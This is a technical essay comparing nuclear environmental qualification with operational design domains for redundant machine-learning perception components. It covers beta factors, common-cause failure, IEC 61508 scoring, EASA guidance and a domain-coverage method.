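# Operational Design Domains and Environmental Qualification: Bounding the Conditions for Redundant Learned Components

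## Redundancy, common causes and operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated system should work. For a self-driving vehicle, these include roads, weather, light and traffic. The car industry introduced the idea, and aviation has since adopted it for systems that contain machine learning. Environmental qualification, an older practice familiar from nuclear power, is documented proof, by test, analysis or experience, that safety equipment will work under the heat, moisture, radiation or vibration it may encounter. Both practices tie a safety claim to a set of conditions. They matter most where a system depends on backups, because one harsh condition can disable every backup at once.

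### Redundancy and independence

This kind of backup is called redundancy, the existence of more than one means of performing a required function. The definition comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) adopts it for a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations. Each element that can perform the safety function on its own is called a channel.

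Two flame detectors may watch the same part of an offshore platform, with either able to start the fire water. Engineers call this arrangement one-out-of-two, or 1oo2, because one working channel out of two is enough. Either detector can also start the water by mistake, so false alarms become more frequent, but designers accept them because a missed fire is much worse.

Suppose that each detector misses one fire in 100. (A fire here is a demand, meaning one occasion on which the safety function must work.) It is tempting to multiply 1/100 by 1/100 and conclude that the pair will miss one fire in 10,000. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so that knowing the first detector has missed a particular fire leaves the odds for the second unchanged. The rule that always holds is

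P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If the second detector misses half of the fires that the first one misses, the pair misses one fire in 200. The second detector then cuts the risk by a factor of two instead of the factor of 100 the designer was counting on.

### Common-cause failure

When redundancy delivers less than expected, the usual reason is common-cause failure, in which two or more channels fail from one shared cause at or near the same time. Definitions differ on partial failures. IEC 61508 counts only events that bring down the whole system, whereas Hauge and colleagues also count a case in which two of four channels fail and the other two keep the function going. The definitions agree for a one-out-of-two pair, because losing both channels means losing the function.

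Channels can also fail together through a cascade, in which one channel's failure changes the conditions for the next, or because they share a part. Hauge and colleagues describe emergency shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire. This looked at first like a typical common-cause failure, but all the valves drew their hydraulic power from a single unit, and air had probably remained in the lines after a recent overhaul. Ideally, an analyst would model that unit as a separate source of failure. Analysts should look for shared parts before crediting two channels with any independence.

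A common-cause failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, the one someone would have to correct to prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several channels to that cause. Hauge and colleagues mention a set of flame detectors that are all in an area exposed to sea spray. The spray is the root cause, and the shared location is the coupling factor. The location would do no damage without the spray, and if the spray reached only one detector, the others would keep working.

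Defences against common-cause failures can remove a root cause or weaken the coupling between components. A sand filter that prevents erosion removes a root cause, as does a redesigned junction box that keeps water out. Moving one of two pressure transmitters to a different pipe segment weakens the coupling. So does diversity, which means performing the same function in different ways, such as measuring the level in a tank by two different physical principles. However, the more types of device a plant has, the less practice its technicians get on each. Hauge and colleagues also expect diversity to help less with valves and pressure transmitters than with level measurement.

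When the root cause is external, like sea spray, the designer cannot remove it and has to reduce the coupling or choose equipment that can withstand the stress. Environmental qualification supports the second option. It gives the engineer evidence that each detector works in the spray, even though the spray and the shared location remain.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers put a number on common-cause failure with the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that also take down its redundant partner. For the two flame detectors, a beta factor of 10% gives

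0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one fire in 1,000 that both detectors miss from a common cause. Pure coincidence adds less than a tenth to that figure. The pair is therefore roughly ten times worse than the multiplication suggested. Better detectors also help less than one would expect. Halving the failure rate of each detector roughly halves the joint rate if the beta factor stays the same, whereas with independent failures it would quarter it.

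Field data suggest that a beta factor of 10% is not pessimistic. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and proposed beta factors of 11% to 20% for the main groups of safety equipment. The data handbook they used for comparison gave 5% to 7%. For fire detectors, the figure rose from 7% to 15%.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Among the level transmitters in the study, 54 had failed dangerously without any automatic alarm, and 13 of those failures came from three common-cause events. Three formulas for the beta factor gave estimates of 24%, 13% and 18% from the same records. The records often did not show which devices belonged to the same safety function. The reviewers therefore counted devices that failed together whether or not they backed each other up, which raises the simplest estimate. Even so, the field estimates exceed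 the handbook values by enough to suggest that designers had assumed too much independence.

### Learned components and their domains

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains that a statistical algorithm infers the intended behaviour from the data. In ordinary engineering, somebody specifies that behaviour and programs it. A typical learned component is a neural network that developers train on labelled street scenes until it can find the pedestrians in new ones.

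A learned component can fail even when nothing in it is broken. A flame detector with salt on its lens has physically changed and can be cleaned, but a network that misses a pedestrian may be running exactly as it did the day before, on a kind of image it never learned to handle. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on failures that arise in a system otherwise free of faults. It also describes networks as brittle, because a change in illumination, weather or sensor noise can drastically change a prediction even when the content of the scene stays the same. Operating conditions therefore matter for learned components too, even when they cause no physical damage.

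The ODD is the usual way to state those conditions. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function", and the car industry commonly accepts this definition. The conditions may restrict environment, geography and time of day, and may require certain traffic or road characteristics to be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

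In practice, an ODD is mostly a list of parameters with permitted ranges. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into environmental ones such as temperature or brightness, operational ones such as altitude or speed, and ones that describe the health of the system, such as whether it must cope with a failed sensor. They note that a model can have a narrower domain than the equipment around it. In their example, a component for the takeoff phase must work from 1,300 feet below sea level up to 15,000 feet. Takeoff data from below sea level are too scarce for training, so the model's domain starts at sea level and something other than the model has to handle the 1,300 feet below it.

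### A shuttle with two networks

The example from here on is a low-speed passenger shuttle. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car-industry standards body, mentions urban areas with predefined routes, pedestrians and cyclists as a possible ODD for such vehicles. The shuttle carries two neural networks of different design, each with its own camera, and either network can stop the vehicle for a pedestrian. This is one-out-of-two redundancy with learned components as the channels, and each pedestrian the shuttle must detect is one demand. The shuttle's ODD allows daylight and light rain but excludes heavy snow.

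Heavy snow would be a textbook common cause of failure. The snow is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both cameras view the same street through it. The ODD deals with this by keeping the shuttle off the road in such conditions. Environmental qualification is a different kind of defence, because it lets the flame detectors keep working in the spray.

The defence depends on a person or system detecting when the shuttle leaves its domain, which is difficult. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a detector for the edge of the domain may itself rely on learned components, for instance to judge light or precipitation from camera images, and will then make errors of its own. A brief change in conditions also does not necessarily count as an exit from the ODD, according to SAE International. For example, a highway feature that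 requires visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch where they have faded, using a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and ask the human to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

The shuttle can also perform worse because of an in-domain shift, which is a change in the inputs that degrades a learned component while every stated ODD parameter stays within its limits. Abrecht and colleagues note that inputs drift over time as sensors age, fashions change, and new kinds of road user appear. Many datasets used to train detectors contain no electric scooters, and a network would generally mistake a scooter rider for a pedestrian. That mistake might be harmless for a shuttle that stops for pedestrians anyway, but the networks may fail to detect the next unfamiliar object at all. The National Academies expect any system in an open environment to encounter novel things while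 still inside its domain.

A shift can occur without anything new appearing. Learning algorithms tend to reach a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases and worse on rare ones, so performance drops when the rare cases become common. The National Academies cite medical imaging systems that move from a university hospital to one with a very different mix of patients. For the shuttle, a new primary school on the route might have the same effect. If the training images contained few small children, both networks could start to miss more pedestrians, even on a dry, bright morning with every parameter within its limits.

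Whether a change counts as an exit or an in-domain shift depends on the limits written into the ODD. If the shuttle's ODD set a limit on camera wear, a camera worn past that limit would take the vehicle out of its domain. With no such limit, the same camera causes an in-domain shift. Kaakai and colleagues use the word novelty for data that satisfy the written ODD but would fall outside it if it included a parameter it lacks. Low winter sun could be such a case for the shuttle. The ODD permits "daylight", and the glare may reach both cameras at once, however differently the developers built the two networks. The sun would then correspond to the sea spray in the flame detector example, and the shared viewing direction to the shared location, but the shuttle would still be within its permitted conditions.

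### Three views of what a domain can do

An engineer can argue that salt water will not disable two qualified flame detectors at once. Does specifying and verifying an operational design domain (ODD) protect redundant learned components in the same way?

One view is that once developers have stated the operational design domain (ODD) and shown that each of two redundant networks works throughout it, conditions inside the domain should no longer threaten both together. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a domain described in human terms differs fundamentally from the one in which the model really works, so relying heavily on the written version leads to false confidence. A third view is that experts often leave the ODD of a complex system incomplete, so developers should derive it from operating data, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues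 (2026) propose in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, and then monitor during operation whether the system is still inside it.

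## How environmental qualification protects redundant equipment

A large pipe break inside containment, the sealed building around a reactor, can expose every sensor and cable in the building to steam, heat and radiation at once. Blanchard and Youngblood, in *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, treat such an environment as a challenge to all exposed components, even ones of different types. They also expect that if one of a group of identical components fails because of it, the others very probably will too. For failures of this kind, the beta factor would be close to 100%, and a second channel would add almost no protection.

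The nuclear industry addresses this problem through environmental qualification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers it in *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2007), a chapter of its plan for staff who review licence applications. The chapter defines qualification as showing that equipment can perform its safety function under significant environmental stresses "in order to avoid common-cause failure". The NRC's 2017 draft revision keeps this definition.

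### What the US rule requires

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the legal requirement for electrical equipment in *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.49. Suppose a reactor has two pressure transmitters inside its containment, and a signal from either one starts the emergency cooling.

The operator first lists the equipment that needs qualification. The list includes the transmitters because the plant relies on them during a design basis event, meaning an accident or other event that the plant's design must withstand. It also includes any device with no safety role of its own whose failure in the steam could stop the transmitters from working, and certain instruments for monitoring the plant after an accident. The rule does not cover earthquakes, which the NRC reviews separately, or equipment in a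 mild environment, meaning one that never becomes significantly more severe than in normal operation.

For each item, the operator records what it must do during and after the accident, the electrical supply on which it can do so, and the conditions at its location. The operator records temperature and pressure as curves over time. These curves must describe the most severe accident during or after which the transmitter has to work, because a transmitter that survives it is expected to survive milder ones. The industry standard for these tests includes sample curves. Under the NRC's guide to meeting the rule, *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety* (1984), an operator can use them in place of the plant's own curves only if an analysis shows that they apply there.

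The operator must also consider humidity and assume chemical conditions at least as severe as those in the plant's most demanding mode of operation. If a malfunction could change the composition of the spray inside the containment, the operator must assume the worst mixture that a single failure in the spray system could produce. For radiation, the operator adds the dose from the most severe accident to the dose from normal operation over the equipment's installed life. For a loss of coolant, the 1984 guide requires analysts to make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that all of the radioactive noble gases, half of the halogens (the group that includes iodine) and 1% of the other fission products escape into the containment instantly.

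Equipment that could end up under water needs qualification for submergence. Operating experience showed that even enclosures well above the flood level can fill with water if moisture gets in and they have no drain holes. The NRC therefore tells its reviewers to check either that water cannot collect or that the equipment inside can work submerged.

Stresses acting together can also do more damage than the sum of what each does alone. *Technical Basis for Environmental Qualification of Microprocessor-Based Safety-Related Equipment* (Korsah, Hassan and colleagues, 1998) defines a synergistic effect as the part of a change that comes solely from stresses acting at the same time, and gives high temperature combined with high humidity as its example for digital equipment. The rule requires operators to consider synergistic effects they believe are significant, which leaves much to their judgement.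 When the NRC wrote its 1984 guide, researchers were still investigating whether testing equipment with radiation and steam one after the other is equivalent to applying both together.

Qualification also adds margins to these conditions for uncertainties that nobody has quantified, such as variations in production and inaccurate test instruments. Equipment that has to work only within the first ten hours of an accident should keep working for at least an hour longer than the accident analysis assumes, unless the operator can justify less. The NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Class 1E Equipment* (1980) explains that the extra hour is needed because a laboratory typically tests a single unit, and that one test has to represent a range of small and large pipe breaks (Class 1E is the industry's name for safety-related electrical equipment).

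A transmitter may have spent decades in the containment before an accident happens. To qualify it by test, the tester must therefore first age a specimen, naturally or artificially, to the condition expected at the end of its installed life. If this is not practicable, the tester may age it to a shorter designated life. The operator must then replace or refurbish the installed transmitters when that life ends, unless further evidence shows that they can last longer.

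The rule permits four methods of qualification:

- testing an identical item under identical conditions, or under similar ones with a supporting analysis
- testing a similar item, with a supporting analysis
- experience with identical or similar equipment under similar conditions, again with an analysis
- analysis combined with partial test data that support its assumptions and conclusions.

The list does not include analysis alone. The laboratory should check that the equipment works before the test exposure, at intervals during it, and afterwards. It should also monitor continuously for momentary failures, such as a relay contact opening for an instant, because a transmitter that works after the test may still have sent a wrong signal during it.

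Finally, the operator keeps a file that an auditor can check for as long as the equipment is in the plant or stored for later use. The file has to show only that the item meets its performance requirements under the conditions predicted for when it must act, up to the end of its qualified life. The qualified life is the period before an accident for which the equipment has been shown to meet its requirements.

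As with the flame detectors in the sea spray, the steam still reaches both transmitters, and the protection comes from evidence that each can withstand it. Blanchard and Youngblood used a risk model of a pressurised water reactor to estimate how much this matters. They sorted the vulnerable components inside the containment into about 50 groups and assumed that any unqualified group would certainly fail in a harsh environment, while a qualified one would never fail because of it. Qualifying 17 well-chosen groups kept the estimated frequency of core damage within 10% of its original value. Qualifying a different set of 13 groups, chosen using standard measures of importance, left the frequency several times higher than the original. Because they assumed that qualification always works, the result indicates which equipment has to survive, but not how reliably qualification ensures that it does.

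### How the rule came about

The rule dates from 1983, but the NRC had been working towards it for several years. In November 1979 its staff produced guidelines for judging the equipment in operating reactors. NUREG-0588 set criteria for newer plants, with stricter ones for those whose construction permits had passed safety review after 1 July 1974. The Commission issued an order on the subject in May 1980, and plants had until 30 June 1982 to qualify their equipment. At meetings in July 1980, the NRC found that some operators were unsure how broad or deep the review should be, so it issued written answers as a supplement to an earlier bulletin.

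The 1983 rule replaced the deadline with a goal of March 1985 or the end of a plant's second refuelling outage after March 1982, whichever came first. Operators could apply for extensions to November 1985, and the Commission could grant longer ones in exceptional cases. Plants already required to qualify equipment under the older guidelines did not need to repeat the work, but replacement parts had to meet the new rule unless there were sound reasons not to. As a result, two plants could both have "qualified" equipment that had met different requirements.

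### The limits of ageing tests

Artificial ageing is probably the weakest step in the process. The usual method relies on the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions. If one reaction dominates the ageing of a cable's insulation, a short time in a hot oven can stand for many years in service:

service time ÷ oven time = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_service − 1/T_oven)].

Here the temperatures are absolute, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the material's reaction rate depends on temperature. For an activation energy of 1 electronvolt, about 24 days at 120°C would represent 40 years at 50°C. This result is very sensitive to E. If the true value were 0.8 electronvolts, the same 24 days would represent only about 11 years, and the test would support a shorter life than the one on file for every cable of that type in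 the plant.

The method also covers only damage that heat accelerates in this way. The NRC acknowledged in 1984 that ageing techniques could not simulate all significant types of degradation, and listed oxygen diffusion, humidity and the build-up of deposits as sources of uncertainty. Natural ageing would avoid the problem but is difficult and costly. The guide therefore suggested combining the Arrhenius method with surveillance, testing and maintenance of selected equipment after installation in the plant. These checks should look for degradation that ovens cannot reproduce and that could disable several items together in an accident.

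In the 1990s, as plants began to consider running beyond their original licences, NRC staff asked whether the weaker requirements for older plants were good enough. They reviewed tests in which Sandia National Laboratories artificially aged qualified cables and then exposed them to accident conditions. Some of the cables failed, and others had only marginal insulation resistance. The NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Electrical Equipment*, its record of what became Generic Issue 168, notes that these tests may have been more severe than the regulations required, so the failures did not prove that the cables would fail in a real accident. After reviewing six more accident tests, results from methods for monitoring cable condition, and information from the industry, the staff concluded that the existing process was adequate for instrumentation and control cables. The NRC closed the issue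 in 2003 without new requirements.

That decision is reassuring about the cables, but reaching it took ten years and new evidence. An error in an ageing test can also lead to common-cause failure, because redundant channels often use the same type of cable, and its life would be overestimated in all of them.

The list of stresses can be incomplete too. When plants began to replace analogue safety equipment with microprocessors, Korsah and colleagues reported that smoke could harm the digital equipment, a stress nobody had considered when qualifying the analogue systems. They did not recommend adding smoke to the standard tests, because the available methods were not good enough, and left the problem to the existing fire protection rules. 10 CFR 50.49 also does not cover mild environments such as control rooms, where much of the new equipment would be installed.

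### From defences to a beta factor

Outside the nuclear industry, engineers often have to put a number on common-cause failure before they have any failures to count. Annex D of IEC 61508-6, a part of the general standard for electronic safety systems, offers a checklist for this purpose. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 questions in the 2010 edition, in eight groups:

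- separation of the channels
- diversity and redundancy
- complexity and maturity of the design
- analysis and feedback of failure data
- procedures and human interface
- competence, training and safety culture
- environmental control
- environmental testing.

Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor, with more points giving a lower beta. Beta ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic, which processes the signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

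The points come in two columns, X and Y. A draft of the standard by IEC (1997) explains that X is for defences that work better when the system runs automatic diagnostic tests, and Y is for the rest. If moisture reaches two channels some minutes apart, a diagnostic test may catch the first failure and shut the plant down safely before the second channel fails. The method therefore uses two scores:

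S = X + Y, for failures that the diagnostics cannot detect;

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y, for failures that they can detect.

Z runs from 0 to 2 and rises with the coverage and frequency of the diagnostic tests. The two scores give two beta factors, β and β_D. The rate of dangerous common-cause failures is the rate of undetected dangerous failures times β, plus the rate of detected ones times β_D.

Two of the questions matter most for a comparison with operational design domains. One is whether the system has passed tests for immunity to all relevant environmental influences, such as temperature, vibration, shock and humidity, at the levels set by recognised standards. In the 1997 draft, a "yes" earns 10 points in each column, more than any other answer. This adds 20 points to S and, with the best diagnostics, 40 to S_D. By comparison, sensors that use different physical principles earn 7.5 points,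 all in the X column.

The other question is whether the system is likely to always operate within the tested range without external environmental control. A "yes" scores only 3 points in X and 1 in Y, although the tests provide little assurance if the system leaves that range. A cabinet that stays cool enough only because the room is air-conditioned does not meet the condition, presumably because an air conditioning failure would heat all the channels in the room together.

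The 1997 draft states that its tables rest on engineering judgement and that there were no known data to calibrate the method, so these points do not measure how much each defence reduces joint failures. Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the 2010 edition still does not explain the basis for its values, which makes it hard to add questions about newer technology.

Hauge and colleagues found a more practical weakness in the checklist, which is that a single improvement has very little effect on the result. A designer who separates redundant components better may get the same beta factor as before, because reaching the next value in the table usually takes better answers to several questions. The researchers also suspect the upper limit of 10% is too low for some plants. Their own estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another.

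Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-Factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, makes the opposite complaint, that the checklist's values are often too pessimistic and lead to unnecessary safety measures. The disagreement may reflect differences between industries. In the railway data behind the thesis, most common-cause failures came from operational factors, whereas the standard puts more emphasis on defences in the design. In either case, a beta factor from the checklist is closer to structured expert opinion than to a measurement.

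### Faults that qualification leaves in place

The level transmitters in the study by Hauge and colleagues show what environmental tests can miss. Their 13 common-cause failures, out of 54 in all, came from events that involved nine, two and two transmitters. The simplest of the three beta-factor estimates is the share of failures that belonged to such events:

13 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.24.

Another formula counts every event as the loss of just two transmitters, alongside the 41 that failed singly:

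(2 × 3) ÷ (41 + 2 × 3) ≈ 0.13.

The two results differ only because of the event with nine failures. A third formula, which also accounts for how many transmitters could have failed together, gives 0.18. This figure assumes groups of nine, because the records did not show which transmitters belonged together.

The nine transmitters failed because they used the wrong measuring principle for their application. Each might have passed every test for heat, moisture and vibration and still have reported the wrong level. Two more failed because of wrong values in their data sheets. Only the remaining pair, which failed from an unknown cause, could have failed because of the environment.

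The results for other equipment were less extreme. For each type, the reviewers divided the causes of common-cause failure among design, environment, and operation and maintenance, relying partly on their own judgement. They attributed between 15% and 35% to the environment. Because equipment for offshore use has presumably had to meet some environmental requirements already, these shares reflect the failures that still occur despite environmental precautions, not the number those precautions prevent. On some of the valves that release pressure in an emergency, for instance, corrosion returned even after the operator had installed weather protection.

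IEC 61508-6 has a related limit in Annex D, which quantifies the effect of "hardware-related common cause failures", according to the publisher's summary, IEC (2010). The IEC draft of 1997 explains why the annex leaves out software. The beta factor ties joint failures to the rate of random hardware failures, but joint software failures depend on how complex the software is. The draft also describes modelling systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or operation, as impracticable. It relies instead on the development methods in another part of the standard to make common software failures acceptably rare, and warns users not to treat the checklist result as an overall failure rate. A draft third edition from IEC (2025) adds methods for redundant devices on one circuit board and for complex semiconductors, but the annex still covers only hardware.

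Korsah and colleagues show environmental qualification as one branch in a chart of defences against common-cause failure, beside others such as diversity, segregation and quality. Those other branches address design faults that all channels share. Passing tests for heat, moisture and vibration could justify a lower beta factor for the shuttle's cameras and computers. But the calculation leaves out any tendency of both networks to miss small children, because that can happen while the hardware works perfectly.

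## The view that a verified domain does the same job

The reasoning behind environmental qualification might still apply to the shuttle's two networks, with a verified ODD in place of the qualified environment. This section reconstructs the argument from standards and engineering practice rather than taking it from one author's published work.

Evidence that each of two transmitters can withstand steam helps even if their failures are not independent. Whatever the condition, both channels can fail only when each of them fails, so

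P(both fail in condition c) ≤ the smaller of P(first fails in c) and P(second fails in c).

Suppose tests show that each of the shuttle's networks misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 in light rain. The pair then misses at most one in 1,000, even if the two networks always fail together. If developers can show the same for every condition in the ODD, no permitted condition can make both networks almost certain to fail, the way steam does with unqualified transmitters.

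This guarantee is modest because it does not show that the second network improves on the first. Qualifying two transmitters guarantees no more than this. But even this guarantee requires evidence about each network in every permitted condition, and aviation has detailed guidance on how to produce that evidence.

### The two practices item by item

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in the second issue of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. The paper anticipates future requirements but is not a regulation. Together with the work of Kaakai and colleagues, it provides a counterpart to each main step in 10 CFR 50.49, the US rule for nuclear equipment.

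| Step | Environmental qualification | Operational design domain | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Temperature, pressure, humidity, chemicals, radiation and submergence at the equipment's location | Altitude, speed, weather, brightness, contrast and blur | Some ODD parameters, such as the structure of the airspace, have no physical unit |
| Extremes | Curves for the most severe accident in which the equipment must work | Edge cases, with one parameter at its limit, and corner cases, with several at their limits | A network can fail in mild conditions after passing in severe ones |
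| Margin | Extra severity or time, such as one more hour of operation | A model domain wider than the one allocated | EASA expects a wider domain only in exceptional cases |
| Combinations | Synergistic effects of stresses acting together | Interactions between parameters | ODD parameters can have too many combinations to test |
| Ageing | Ageing of the specimen before the accident test | Sensor wear and drift in the data | Nobody can age the outside world in advance |
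| Verification | Type test, usually on a single unit | Test data that cover the whole ODD | Coverage shows where tests took place, not whether the model passed |
| Records | Qualification file for each item | Traceability from each dataset to its sources and the ODD | The records must also explain how developers collected and processed the data |

A transmitter that survives the most severe accident should survive milder ones, so a single worst-case test can cover both. A learned component needs broad test coverage instead, because a network that works in harsh conditions can still fail in mild ones. A pedestrian detector, for example, might pass its tests in fog and then fail on a clear day because of an unusual coat. EASA therefore expects developers to check a model's stability throughout its ODD, in ordinary cases as well as edge and corner cases. A model is stable if its output changes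 little when the input contains a small disturbance, such as sensor noise. Separate robustness tests cover adverse weather, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs, which testers seek out because they may disrupt the model.

Broad coverage requires many more tests when conditions interact. EASA expects developers to evaluate performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. With ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 1,125 ways to combine two ranges from different parameters, but almost 10 million ways to combine ranges from all ten. Testing pairs is feasible, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as rain, low light and a worn lens. The guidance also calls for test data that cover the whole ODD, which is much harder to achieve.

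A wider model domain is one possible margin. Another is a margin on the performance requirements, which EASA suggests because models tend to make more errors in operation than on their training data. Statistical learning theory can put an upper limit on this gap, but for large neural networks the limit is often too high to be useful unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. A large, separate test set can give a tighter limit. Both limits apply to the average over all inputs, so a network could meet either one and still fail often in a small part of its ODD. The argument for a verified domain needs a limit for each condition. EASA comes closer to this when it suggests that developers identify the regions of the ODD where errors are most common.

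The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, so the model itself does not age, but its sensors do. Developers can prepare for some of this ageing by making blur or contrast an ODD parameter and testing the model on degraded images. Changes in the outside world are harder to prepare for. Heating a cable in an oven can bring it close to the condition expected after 40 years, but there is no equivalent test for how streets will have changed by then. EASA recommends looking for drift in data recorded during operation, which detects drift only after it has begun.

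Records matter more for learned components than the comparison with a qualification file suggests. EASA expects developers to collect data according to the ODD, trace every dataset back to its source through any intermediate versions, and show that each processing step is reproducible. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a data point at 20,000 feet lies outside the domain of a take-off model, but a scaling error can change it to 2,000 feet, where it looks like ordinary take-off data. A check against the ODD limits would miss this error, but tracing the point back to its source could reveal it. If developers train two redundant networks on the same faulty dataset, both may learn the wrong response.

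EASA also advises that designers who duplicate a function to improve reliability take particular care to confirm that they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. A developer who had verified both of the shuttle's networks throughout the ODD would therefore still have to compare the networks' errors.

### Allocating the domain from aircraft to model

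Aviation engineers allocate a domain to each part of a system, just as a nuclear operator records the conditions at each item's location. Kaakai and colleagues begin with the operational domain, which specifies all the foreseeable conditions in which the whole product must work. Engineers assign each subsystem the part of this domain in which it must work. They then refine that part for the machine learning constituent, a group of hardware and software items that contains one or more models and the processing of their inputs and outputs, and finally set a domain for each model. The domain at each level below the whole product is an ODD.

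The example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the local speed of sound). A learned subsystem handles take-off, and the domains nest as follows:

- aircraft: the whole flight envelope
- take-off subsystem: the low, slow part of the envelope
- machine learning constituent: Mach 0 to 0.4, from −1,300 to 15,000 feet
- model: Mach 0 to 0.4, from 0 to 15,000 feet, for lack of data from below sea level.

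Some combinations of values within these ranges never occur. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would mean starting a take-off run at that altitude, where no runway exists, so Kaakai and colleagues call it an infeasible corner case and place it outside the ODD. EASA also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another.

Some other part of the system has to enforce each boundary between these domains. The model must not receive inputs from below sea level, so the constituent has to recognise them and either block them or switch to another function. EASA expects inputs outside the ODD to be detected by a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether inputs or conditions remain acceptable. This is fairly simple for altitude, which is a single number with a limit. Camera images are much harder to check, and EASA suggests techniques for judging whether an image resembles the expected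 data.

The boundary itself may be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the designers meant to exclude such aircraft, the constituent's domain should have extended to about Mach 0.5, and the missing requirement would become apparent only in service. A nuclear operator who underestimated the temperature of an accident would make the same kind of mistake, and it would affect every transmitter qualified to that temperature. Two redundant models would share the error if developers tested both against the same written limit.

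How ODDs are allocated also determines where a system has redundancy to protect. Suppose the ODD of one of the shuttle's networks includes light rain, while the other's is limited to dry weather. Both networks keep running in light rain, but only one has been verified for it. The shuttle therefore has two verified channels only where the ODDs overlap. Kaakai and colleagues mainly considered a single model in a single constituent and left the safety implications of several models to future work, so their framework does not specify how to allocate ODDs to a redundant pair.

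### A method for showing coverage

Engineers need evidence of domain coverage, meaning that testing or training data reach all relevant parts of an ODD. EASA requires a "necessary level" of completeness but does not specify that level. One approach it suggests is to divide the ODD into small boxes and count the data points in each. In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues turned this idea into a step-by-step method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

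They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to change their vertical speed to avoid a mid-air collision. Its ODD has five variables: the altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder) relative to the pilot's own, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two are closest, and the previous advice to the pilot.

The method starts with parameter grouping, in which developers combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Grouping reduces the number of combinations to test but can hide a distinction that matters for safety, so developers should check the grouped parameter, for instance by temporarily dividing it more finely. The researchers skipped this step for VerticalCAS because it has so few variables.

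The next step, dependency analysis, distinguishes relationships set by physical laws, such as how an aircraft's maximum vertical speed limits its climb in ten seconds, from those that developers must estimate from data, such as how often fog coincides with low light. Even if a statistical model shows that a combination of conditions is rare, developers still need to test it if they aim to cover everything.

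Developers then use these relationships as constraints to remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. In the VerticalCAS study the intruder flies level, and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With τ seconds left before the closest approach, the aircraft can come dangerously close only if their difference in altitude is no greater than

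h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + (3,200/60) × τ) feet.

The 1,500 feet is the ODD limit, and the 100 feet is the vertical separation below which the researchers count a near collision. With ten seconds left, h_max is about 633 feet, so the method drops combinations with a larger gap. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range remains relevant. Where the relationship is only statistical, developers may remove very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees.

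The researchers also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically, reasoning that these are not critical. This exclusion is more debatable than the altitude limit. A descending aircraft could still level off and climb back towards the intruder, perhaps because of a wrong advisory from the system under test.

The next step, discretization, divides each remaining parameter into ranges, or bins. Bins should be narrower where a parameter has more influence on safety, which the researchers call its criticality. A dangerous gap can go unnoticed inside a bin that is too wide, while bins that are too narrow produce an unmanageable number of combinations. For VerticalCAS, the researchers assumed constant criticality and used bins of equal width for each parameter. Each altitude bin spans 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and each time bin lasts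 one second.

Finally, the developers compare their test data with the remaining combinations:

coverage = combinations containing at least one data point ÷ all remaining combinations.

The method requires a coverage of 1. If coverage is lower, the method lists the missing combinations, and developers can turn these into new test scenarios and repeat the calculation.

### What the numbers mean

With all five variables, VerticalCAS has

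100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000

combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by fixing the intruder's vertical speed and leaving out the previous advice. The physical constraints and the removal of diverging encounters brought the number down by another 60%, to 76,416.

| Combinations | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
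| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

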